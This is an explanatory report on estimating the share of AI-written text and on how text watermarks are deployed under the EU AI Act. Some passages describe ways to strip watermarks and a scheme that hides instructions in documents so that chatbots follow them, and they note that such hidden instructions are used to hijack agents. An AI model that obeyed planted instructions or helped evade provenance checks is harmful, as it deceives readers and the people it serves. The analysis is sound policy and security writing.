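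A mixture estimate also uses word frequencies, but compares the texts with known samples of both human and AI writing. Suppose a word appears in 2 percent of human sentences and 10 percent of AI sentences. If it appears in 4 percent of the sentences in this month's press releases, a mix of one quarter AI and three quarters human sentences would explain that. Real estimates use many words and find the mix that best fits them all.

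The weak point is the AI sample, which researchers have to generate themselves. If different prompts had produced the word in only 6 percent of AI sentences, the same press releases would appear to be half AI-written. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) describes a way to make the sample realistic by having a model condense a human text and then expand it.

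The remaining method is to run a trained detector on a sample of documents and count those it flags. Unlike the other two, it classifies each document individually, so researchers can compare newspapers or websites.

These methods count different things. If AI reworded a tenth of the sentences in 80 out of 100 papers, a perfect vocabulary count would give 80 percent, because it includes every paper with any AI wording. A perfect mixture estimate would give 8 percent, the share of all sentences that AI reworded. A detector that ignores light editing might flag almost none of the papers.

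### How false positives distort low estimates

A detector's false positives matter most when AI text is rare. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports that the detector Pangram flagged just under 1 percent, or about 430, of 44,803 opinion pieces published in three leading newspapers between August 2022 and September 2025. At the false-positive rate of 0.08 percent that Jabarian and Imas measured on news, about 36 of those flags would be wrong. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1 percent would flag about 450 pieces even if people had written all of them.

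Researchers can correct for such errors if they know how often the detector is wrong. The corrected share of AI text is

(share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

If a detector flags 10 percent of pages, catches 70 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 5 percent of human text, the true share of AI text is (10 − 5)/(70 − 5), or about 8 percent. If it flags only 6 percent of pages, the true share is about 1.5 percent, and a one-point error in the 5 percent false-positive rate could roughly double that figure or reduce it to zero.

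*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* uses a more elaborate version of this correction. Its data come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and its main detector is a free version of Pangram. Because AI text was very rare before 2022, flags on older pages show how often the detector mistakes human text for AI text. Test data from the detector's makers had suggested a threshold with a 1 percent error rate, but the detector wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of the older English-only pages and 28.5 percent of those that mix English with another language. The corrected estimate for mixed-language pages in August 2026 is 20 percent. This is lower than the detector's error rate on such pages, so it depends heavily on the correction.

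### Recent estimates

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) gives mixture estimates for complaints, press releases and job advertisements. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues ran the free version of Pangram on 490,000 English web pages. The table lists their results with those of the other large studies.

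| Kind of text | Date | Share | What the share counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | December 2025 | 89% | Papers with any AI wording | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Biomedical abstracts | December 2025 | 68% | Abstracts with any AI wording | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Financial complaints by consumers | Late 2024 | about 18% | Text written with AI help | *Computational Approaches* |
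| Corporate press releases | Late 2024 | up to 24% | Text written with AI help | *Computational Approaches* |
| United Nations press releases | Late 2024 | nearly 14% | Text written with AI help | *Computational Approaches* |
| US newspaper articles | June to September 2025 | 9.1% | Articles flagged as partly or wholly AI | *AI use in American newspapers* |
| Web pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% | Pages with AI-written or AI-edited text, corrected | *The uneven rise* |
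| English web pages | July 2026 | 10% | Pages flagged, uncorrected | Bestvater and colleagues |
| English web pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% | Pages flagged, uncorrected | Bestvater and colleagues |

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) used a mixture model to estimate that language models had substantially changed between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the text in peer reviews for four AI conferences. In November 2025, Pangram flagged 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, also an AI conference, as wholly AI-written. Pangram sells the detector it used, and AI researchers probably use chatbots more than most other reviewers do.

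Wikipedia had less AI text in the one large count, which is now old. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) set detectors to flag 1 percent of articles from before modern chatbots. The detectors then flagged just over 5 percent of English articles created in August 2024, so roughly 4 percent were probably flagged correctly.

AI text is unevenly spread. The newspaper study found it in 1.7 percent of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and in 9.3 percent at smaller ones. On the web, *The uneven rise* puts the share at 29.5 percent for .com addresses but about 6 percent for American government and university addresses. The paper also ranks sites by how many other sites link to them, with links from well-connected sites counting more. The share is 11.6 percent on the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive,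 and 27.5 percent on the least connected, many of which belong to small businesses and local groups. People who mostly read large sites therefore see less AI text than the average for all pages.

### Why the estimates clash

Two estimates of the share of English web pages with AI writing differ by a factor of three, though both used Common Crawl and the same detector. Bestvater and colleagues found AI writing on 10 percent of pages in July 2026, while *The uneven rise* estimates 33 percent for English-only pages in August.

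Short pages may explain part of the gap. *The uneven rise* leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which are 42 percent of the archive, and Pew doesn't mention such a filter in describing its method. If 42 percent of Pew's pages were also that short and the detector flagged none of them, the flagged pages would be 10 percent of all pages but 17 percent of the longer ones. The detector also missed about 27 percent of wholly AI-written English text in tests. Correcting for these misses and for false positives would raise the 17 percent to about 22 percent.

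The detector's threshold could explain more of the gap. Pew Research Center chose a threshold at which the free detector agreed closely with Pangram's commercial one. At that threshold, the free detector flagged only about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5 percent in the other study, so it probably missed more AI text as well. Pew's 10 percent is therefore probably too low, but the 33 percent depends on test collections that may not resemble ordinary web pages.

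Pew's results for .gov pages also show that an uncorrected count can reveal little when the numbers are small. Its threshold flagged five of 669 pages in early 2026 and two of 445 in early 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

Pew's two figures differ because one covers all pages and the other only recent ones. Many pages in a crawl are older than ChatGPT. The figure for recent pages is less certain, since only 10 to 15 percent of pages give a publication date, and those pages may not be typical. Pew notes that Dolezal and colleagues, using the Internet Archive, also found AI text on 35 percent of newly published websites.

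Graphite, a marketing firm, reports a much higher share. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Graphite ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles and lists. It classified 48 percent of new ones as mainly AI-written two years after ChatGPT's release, and about half since early 2025. Graphite has a commercial interest in online articles, a format marketers favour. The articles came from Common Crawl, which contains few paywalled pages, where professional journalism is more common. "Half of new articles" is therefore a poor estimate for new writing in general. In American newspapers, for example, the share was 9 percent.

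If Graphite is right that the AI-written share of new articles has levelled off, the share of all pages could still rise for years as new pages join old ones, but that rise would normally slow down. *The uneven rise* finds that it sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since. Most of the increase came from the least connected sites, where many pages are not articles.

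Estimates of how many scientific papers contain AI-written text vary with the method. For 2024, earlier studies that subtracted the expected word frequency from the observed one found AI wording in 12 to 16 percent of papers or abstracts. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 31 percent for abstracts and 52 percent for full papers. Their estimates are higher because their method allows for documents that would have contained the words anyway. They also cite two mixture estimates for the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024, 35 percent and 18 percent, which used different prompts and models to generate their AI samples.

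The estimate of 89 percent depends on the share of human papers that contain none of the chosen words, and it becomes less reliable as that share shrinks. Holzwarth and colleagues did a similar calculation for all of 2025. The share of papers with at least one such word had risen from 83 percent in 2022 to 95 percent, which gave an estimate of 68 percent AI use. If people had picked up some of these words from reading AI text, so that 88 percent of papers would have contained one without any AI editing, the estimate would fall to 7/12, or 58 percent. Some authors also avoid words that now sound like AI, which would make the estimate too low. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70 percent of respondents said they used AI for help with writing, which supports a high figure.

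*Computational Approaches* found that detected AI use in complaints and press releases had levelled off by 2024, and suggests that either actual use had peaked or newer models' text had become harder to recognise. Later figures for science and the web make a general peak unlikely, but AI use may still have peaked in complaints and press releases.

Studies have also found opposite differences between English and other languages. On the web as a whole, AI text is about twice as common on English-only pages as on pages with no English. In American newspapers, 31 percent of articles in other languages contained AI text, compared with 8 percent of English ones. Most of the non-English articles were in Spanish, and the study suggests that bilingual local papers rely heavily on AI translation. In the same study, Pangram became less likely to flag 300 English articles after a model translated them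 into other languages, so translation alone probably didn't cause false alarms.

### How much new AI text carries a mark

The share of new AI text that carries a watermark depends on which models people use and on each company's rules. Of the large providers, Google marks Gemini's text and Anthropic marks Claude's worldwide. According to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), OpenAI marks eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex only in the European Union, but customers who use its models through their own software can choose to add the watermark anywhere in the world.

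Anthropic now lists 19 Claude models that support the watermark, including several released before the EU rule took effect. For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a user changes the temperature or two related settings. The watermark also covers text that customers get through other companies' cloud services, except for text from Claude Opus 3.

Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, are the hardest to cover with watermarks, because their users control the software that picks each token and can leave the watermark out. Monash Lens also expects companies outside the EU's reach to keep offering unmarked services.

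Published counts of AI text rarely identify the model that wrote it, so any estimate of how much is watermarked needs assumptions. Suppose ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services write 50 percent of new public AI text, Gemini and Claude together write 30 percent, and all other models write 20 percent. If all of the text from Gemini and Claude is watermarked, along with a tenth of OpenAI's and none of the rest, coverage is 35 percent. If OpenAI watermarked everything, coverage would rise to 80 percent. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's choice outside the EU affects coverage more than all the open-weight models together.

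Coverage is lower if open-weight models write a large share of public text. If they write half of it, and the rest is split between marked and unmarked services in the same proportions as before, coverage would be about 22 percent now and at most 50 percent if all the large companies marked everything. Firms that produce web pages in bulk have a particular reason to use a cheap downloadable model, or OpenAI's API with the watermark off.

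People may also switch to unmarked models because of the watermark. *Position* (2025), a paper on companies' incentives, argues that a text watermark meant only to prevent misuse gives a company little direct benefit and can push users towards competitors that don't use one. If a fifth of the marked text in the first example moved to other models, coverage would fall from 35 to 28 percent.

Coverage also caps the share of AI text that detectors can find. If coverage were 35 percent and detectors caught 80 percent of watermarked text, they would find 28 percent of new AI text, and a smaller share of text that people had shortened, translated or reworded.

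### Old text and new text

Some critics argue that watermarks came too late. Laurence Liang's *A Case for Watermarking Generative Models* raises the problem that AI text is already all over the web with nothing to link it to a model. If most AI text is unmarked, a reader who finds no watermark learns very little about whether AI wrote the text.

The share of AI text that carries a watermark depends partly on how much unmarked AI text already exists. Suppose this text equals three years' output at the present rate, and half of all new AI text is marked. After three more years at that rate, there would be six years' worth of AI text, of which one and a half years' worth, or a quarter, would be marked.

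AI text was on 24 percent of web pages in August 2026, and that share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, so about three years of growth is a reasonable estimate of the total. Actual output is larger than the growth, because some AI pages disappear or replace older AI pages.

In general, if c is the share of new AI text that carries a mark, the marked share of all AI text after t years is

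c × t / (3 + t)

| Time since marking began | 35% of new AI text marked | 50% marked | 80% marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9% of all AI text | 13% | 20% |
| 3 years | 18% | 25% | 40% |
| 6 years | 23% | 33% | 53% |
| 12 years | 28% | 40% | 64% |

Even after 12 years, marked text would make up a smaller share of all AI text than of new AI text. If AI output kept growing, the backlog's share of the total would shrink faster. With 50 percent coverage and output rising by half each year from the present rate, 31 percent of all AI text would be marked after three years, instead of 25 percent.

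The critics are right that a missing watermark is weak evidence that a page is free of AI text. If the share of web pages containing AI text kept rising by about 8 points a year, it would reach 48 percent after three years. If half of the new AI text were marked, 12 percent of all pages would carry a watermark, and a detector that caught 80 percent of those would flag just under 10 percent of all pages. A page it didn't flag would still have about a 42 percent chance of containing AI text, compared with 48 percent before the test.

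A positive result loses much less value, because unmarked AI text is as unlikely as human text to match the key strongly.

Most uses of a detector also concern new text, such as the essays a teacher checks this week or the submissions an editor checks this month. Suppose 35 of 100 new submissions come from AI and half of those are watermarked. A detector that catches 80 percent of the watermarked ones finds 14, however many AI pages people published in 2024. The backlog affects this use only if someone submits an old AI text as new.

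But low coverage limits the test on new text too. The 86 submissions without a flag include 21 written by AI, so each has a 24 percent chance of being AI-written. An editor can act on the 14 flags but can't assume that people wrote the other submissions.

Spam filters could benefit even if only some AI-generated text carries a watermark. A commenter under the post *Watermarking considered overrated* argues that much spam comes from unsophisticated people who wouldn't remove a watermark even if filters looked for it. Filters could block these spammers, at least until they switched to a model that doesn't watermark its text, even if more careful spammers got through.

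### Filtering training data

The backlog matters much more to companies that collect web text to train new models. They worry that models trained on earlier models' output will gradually get worse, which is called model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on human text, then trained each new version on the previous version's output. Rare kinds of content disappeared first, and later versions produced increasingly poor text. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original human data in every round, the decline was minor.

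That experiment replaced most or all of the human text, whereas the real web adds AI text to what people have already written. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that models did not collapse when AI text accumulated alongside the original data. Companies also deliberately train models on AI text that they have selected for quality. The evidence therefore supports keeping plenty of human text and removing bad AI text, but not removing all AI text.

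The newspaper study checked articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and found invented claims in 41 percent of them. Such claims were 8.2 times as likely there as in articles labelled human-written. *The uneven rise* raises another concern, that future models will write less like people and more like earlier models. A watermark doesn't directly reveal either problem, because accurate and inaccurate text from the same model carry the same mark.

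For old text, a company can use the date instead. Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, and the pages it saved before late 2022 contain almost no AI writing. They are a large supply of human text, but they don't cover later events. For pages written between ChatGPT's release and widespread watermarking, a trained detector is the main option.

Suppose a company wants to filter AI text out of 1,000 English-only pages from August 2026, about 328 of which contain it. At the error rates in *The uneven rise*, the free version of Pangram would remove about 238 of those pages and 30 of the 672 human ones, reducing the AI share from 33 percent to 12 percent. Now suppose the company relied on watermarks instead, a quarter of the AI pages carried one, and the company could run every provider's detector. If the detectors caught 80 percent of the watermarked pages, the company would remove only 66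 AI pages, leaving an AI share of 28 percent. In the real collection from August 2026, far fewer than a quarter of the AI pages could have carried a watermark.

Each provider holds its own key, so in practice a company can search freely only for its own models' text. Anthropic could still use this to stop a future Claude from learning Claude's habits from the web, starting with text from late 2026. To remove ChatGPT's text as well, Anthropic would need OpenAI to watermark that text and give it access to the detector for billions of pages.

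## What happened when companies deployed watermarks

OpenAI had a working text watermark in 2022 but did not use it. Google began marking Gemini's text in 2024. Anthropic followed in August 2026 and OpenAI in October, both in response to a European Union rule. At the rule's last deadline, in December, hardly anyone outside approved organisations could test for the marks.

### OpenAI's unused method

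In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's tool, which grew out of Aaronson's work, had been ready for about a year. It also reported that in a worldwide survey for OpenAI in April 2023, people favoured a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. But when OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users that month, nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't, and 69 percent expected detection to lead to false accusations. According to God of Prompt's summary, the newspaper attributed the delay to concern about false positives and competition.

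OpenAI gave other reasons on a web page it updated that month, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*. The watermark survived light paraphrasing but not translation or rewording by another model. If a user told ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleted those characters, the detector would calculate the wrong keyed numbers. OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for people who aren't native English speakers.

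The technical objection is right about determined cheats, but it doesn't explain the whole delay. OpenAI released a watermark two years later, when EU law required one, even though rewording easily removes that watermark too.

### Google's early start

Google introduced its watermark in the Gemini app and website in 2024 and published the SynthID-Text software that October. Anyone can use the software to watermark text from their own model, but not to check text for Gemini's watermark, because Google keeps its own keys secret.

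For two years Google marked its text while ChatGPT, its largest rival, did not, which is the situation OpenAI's users had been asked to imagine. Google faced no backlash comparable to the one against Claude. Masnick (2026) remarks in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* that people were angry with Anthropic even though Google had apparently been doing something similar. Many Gemini users may not have known about the mark, so Google's experience is weak evidence of how customers react when they do know.

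### What the EU requires

The rule is Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which applies to providers, the companies that supply AI systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide as EU transparency rules* quotes the central requirement, that output be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Systems that only help with editing and don't substantially change what the user put in are exempt.

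Article 50(2) has applied to newly launched systems since 2 August 2026, while systems already on the market had until 2 December. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, attributes the extra four months to an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and notes that most of the chatbots people used that summer were older systems.

The hidden mark is separate from any label that readers see. Under Article 50(4), organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg advises that this review must be genuine and documented. A newspaper can therefore publish an unlabelled article by Claude once an editor has checked it, though the text would still carry Claude's watermark.

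The Act does not specify a method of marking. A voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic signed in July 2026, adds some detail. Under the Code, providers should build a mark that software can detect into text and give certain outside organisations a way to test for it, but passages under 200 tokens are exempt. A company that signs and follows the Code is presumed to be obeying the law. About 190 organisations signed, 82 of them as providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

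### Two ways to comply

Anthropic marks text from its supported models in every country. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka wondered why, since the software adds the mark during generation and could do so only for EU users. Someone pointed out to him that the Act covers Anthropic because it offers Claude on the EU market and Claude's output may end up there. Anthropic explained in its August article on the watermark that it has no durable way yet to limit the mark by region. It says it will keep looking at other approaches.

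As Rijo reports, OpenAI announced on 5 October that eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex would carry its textGrain watermark in the EU within weeks, on both free and paid plans. It declined to make the mark a global default, saying that a regional start gave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". Customers in any country who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) still choose whether to switch the mark on.

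OpenAI's decision suggests that limiting watermarks to one region is feasible. But the limit depends on where the user is, not where the text is read. If an American agency uses ChatGPT to write a brochure for customers in Paris, the brochure will probably be unmarked, while a letter that a Parisian writes with ChatGPT to a friend in Chicago will be marked.

### The December deadline

The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine for failing to mark output as €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Some Chinese news reports had mistakenly put it at 7 percent. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) explains that 7 percent is the penalty for breaking a ban, effective the same day, on AI-generated intimate images of people who haven't consented.

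By early December, Anthropic had extended its watermark to models as old as Claude Opus 3, although its help page still described the work on older models as in progress. OpenAI took longer to finish its launch, which the Japanese company Timewell (2026) described on 6 November as "EU-first, rolling out". Mistral published its watermark design on the day of the deadline.

Enforcement had barely begun. According to 凤凰网, Poland's AI office opened on 28 October, the first national enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up. It can inspect companies, order them to fix problems, take systems out of use and impose fines. But the EU was still drafting common technical standards for marks and for making detectors work together. A regulator could punish a company for marking nothing, but would have more trouble punishing one for a weak mark. OpenAI can argue that a watermark which usually disappears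 when a quarter of the words change is as robust as current technology allows.

### Who may run the detectors

| Company | Text it marks | Who can use the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | Early testers and people admitted from a waiting list, under the terms of 2025 |
| Anthropic | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, and selected businesses that have to check their own output |
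| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and API text if the customer switches the mark on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Google opened its detector in May 2025 and invited journalists, other media professionals and researchers to join a waiting list. In August 2026, Anthropic planned a free detection service that users and third parties could run, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026). By December the service was in private preview. Those who may apply include regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and Anthropic plans to widen access over time. A university can therefore apply to use the detector, but a student it accuses can't run the test on their own.

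OpenAI decides on applications case by case. Its detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark, without identifying the user or revealing the conversation. The company kept the detector off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives.

The public can check some other kinds of file, using Anthropic's checker for signed notes attached to files or OpenAI's tools for images and audio. Text is harder to check because short or edited passages often lose the mark. A public detector would also let cheats keep changing words until the test came back negative. Those are reasons for caution, but trained detectors make mistakes too, and anyone can buy access to them. A company could reduce the risk of false accusations by setting a strict threshold.

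The restrictions also make the detectors' record hard to judge. The evidence behind the NeurIPS rejections came from Pangram, which outsiders could test and criticise. If an approved organisation misuses or misreads a watermark detector, the author may never learn that the test took place, and outsiders can't repeat the test.

*Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) quotes Aaronson on the day of the deadline as "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

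### How customers reacted

Within days of Anthropic's announcement, dozens of people wrote on X that they had cancelled Claude because of the watermark. 凤凰网 summarises Business Insider's interviews with four of them. Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, gave up a plan that starts at $100 a month and moved to other tools, including xAI's Grok. He used Claude mainly for programming, but also for research and revision at work. He feared that Claude would leave a mark on his own writing even when it only translated the text, corrected the spelling or fixed the citations, which could cause trouble in workplaces with strict rules on AI.

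Others had less sympathetic reasons. Gizmodo notes that some wanted to hide their AI use from clients or teachers who expected human work. Losing these customers still hurts Anthropic, but for everyone else it is a sign that the watermark deters deception.

None of this measures how many customers left. Anthropic told Business Insider only a few days after the announcement that it had seen no increase in cancellations, but it gave no figures. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* also found no evidence of a material loss of subscribers. Gizmodo adds that people regularly announce on X that they are leaving AI companies, and that some of those cancelling Claude also cited an unrelated newspaper article about the family of Anthropic's chief executive.

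Claude's situation in August 2026 closely matched the one in OpenAI's survey, since Claude had a watermark and ChatGPT didn't. If nearly 30 percent of Claude's customers had left, Anthropic could hardly have said that cancellations were flat. The comparison is loose, however, because the survey asked ChatGPT users whether they would use the product less, which a customer can do without cancelling. Businesses may also take months to change supplier. The immediate loss was probably small, and the survey probably overstated what people would do, but a slow decline in use would not yet have shown up.

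### Objections that are not about wording

Even a watermark with no effect on quality changes a product people have already chosen, and Claude's users can't refuse it. One reply is that anyone who wanted to hide their use of AI would turn off an optional watermark, and those are the people it matters most to catch. Readers also have an interest in knowing where a text came from, and writers who conceal it don't ask for their consent. These are good arguments for marking essays and articles but poor ones for marking private notes that nobody else will read. Clear notice before people pay would answer part of the objection without reducing the number of marked texts. OpenAI's API lets customers choose, but this leaves much of their text unmarked.

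A second complaint concerns people who use AI only to improve their own writing. Axios warned that press releases drafted by people could carry an AI signature because Claude had tidied or translated them. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that Claude's mark is also applied to proofread text, which the Act exempts, while a publisher can print a wholly AI-written article without a label. Masnick thinks the burden will fall mostly on legitimate users, including people writing in a second language and some disabled people, because a test for whether some AI was used does not distinguish them from cheats.

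When Claude only proofreads an essay, its few corrections usually leave too faint a mark to detect, but a translation or thorough rewrite can leave a detectable one. Anthropic could switch the mark off for editing requests, but then a student could paste in a rough outline, ask Claude to "edit" it into an essay and receive unmarked text. Honest users therefore depend on teachers and employers treating a match as a reason to ask how the writer used Claude. Anthropic's help page supports this approach by warning that Claude may not be the original author. Teachers and employers may not follow that advice, and until they do, the watermark harms honest users.

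Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing about the user, the user's organisation or the conversation, but outsiders without the secret key have to take its word for this. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a related danger that the human rights group WITNESS identified. A filmmaker who sends footage to reporters anonymously could expose herself because her editing software had asked for her name and email address when she installed it. That example concerns the signed notes attached to media files. A watermark that only shows whether Claude was involved holds no such details, but the example explains why people want more than a company's assurance.

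Letting an independent auditor inspect the system would be better than publishing the keys. Anyone who had Claude's key could change words until the mark vanished, or write a text that fitted the key and pass it off as Claude's. The auditor could confirm that the system doesn't encode user identities, and could rerun a disputed test for someone accused of using AI, without revealing the key.

The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan raised a different objection in 2023, in the post *Watermarking considered overrated?*. A watermark works only while the company controls the final draw of each word. Suppose a researcher can see that a model gives "overcast" a probability of 55 percent and "grey" 30 percent. The researcher's own software can make the draw with ordinary random numbers, add the chosen word to the text and request the next probabilities. The result is unmarked text of the same quality.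 This is even easier for someone who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. To protect its watermark, a company would have to keep the weights and probabilities, and perhaps some of the model's internal calculations, from most researchers. Filan thought some of the research this would prevent could be important for safety, and that losing it would outweigh the benefit of catching cheats. He added that readers usually want to know whether the supposed author stands behind a text, which a digital signature can establish.

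The conflict is real, but companies also keep weights secret for other reasons, such as competition and security, so dropping watermarks would not by itself open their models to researchers. Companies could also give trusted researchers access under an agreement not to publish unmarked text. And as long as good downloadable models exist, cheats have little need to reconstruct Claude's output one word at a time. Filan's argument is strongest against a company that would reveal token probabilities to all its customers if it didn't have a watermark to protect. In that case the watermark does hinder research, even though readers would notice no difference in the text.

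### The incentive to let others go first

If only one company watermarks its text, it risks losing customers to rivals, while most of the benefit goes to teachers, editors and other readers who may never pay it. Suppose two companies have 100 customers each. If only one watermarks its text, it loses 10 to the other. If both do, each loses only 2, who switch to downloadable models.

| | Rival leaves text unmarked | Rival marks text |
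|---|---|---|
| Company leaves text unmarked | 100 customers | 110 customers |
| Company marks text | 90 customers | 98 customers |

Whatever the rival does, the company keeps more customers by leaving its text unmarked. Both may therefore refuse to watermark, even if each would accept losing 2 customers to have both companies' text marked. A rule that applies to both removes the main fear, that the rival won't follow.

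The rule also has to make refusing to watermark expensive. If every customer brings in the same revenue, a fine of 3 percent of turnover equals a year's revenue from 3 customers. Refusal saves 10 or 12 customers in this example, so a company might prefer to pay the fine. But if only a fifth of its customers live in the EU and it marks only their text, refusal saves at most 2.4 customers, and the maximum fine exceeds the revenue from them. A regulator that can take a system off the market has a far stronger threat. If Anthropic's early experience is typical, the true loss of customers is much smaller than in the table, and even a modest fine would be enough.

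The same reasoning supports OpenAI's regional approach. The EU rule makes it worthwhile to watermark text for Europeans but gives companies little more reason to do so elsewhere. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in the same week as the EU rule, covers images, video and audio but not text. Neither law therefore gives an American company without European customers a reason to watermark its chatbot's text.

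The *Position* paper on companies' incentives attributes slow adoption to competition, disputes over who should control detectors, marks that don't survive editing and the difficulty of identifying a text's source correctly. It looks for uses in which the people who want a mark also arrange it. Its proposals include letting users choose a mark when they want to show where their text came from, and using marks to keep AI text out of datasets.

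Its main example is "in-context" watermarking. A conference organiser hides an instruction in a paper, such as to favour certain words, before sending it to a reviewer. If the reviewer breaks the rules and pastes the whole paper into a chatbot, the chatbot follows the instruction and produces a review with a pattern the organiser can recognise. Ordinary users get unmarked text, so they lose nothing in quality. The organiser knows which pattern to look for and can run the test without asking an AI company.

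Hidden instructions solve the incentive problem only for people who control the document that a cheat will paste into a chatbot. A teacher could hide an instruction in an essay question, but a newspaper can't do the same for an unsolicited article. A careful reviewer could also find the instruction and delete it. The method conflicts with security too. Attackers use hidden instructions to take control of AI agents, so companies train their models to ignore them. As that training improves, chatbots will leave the mark less often.
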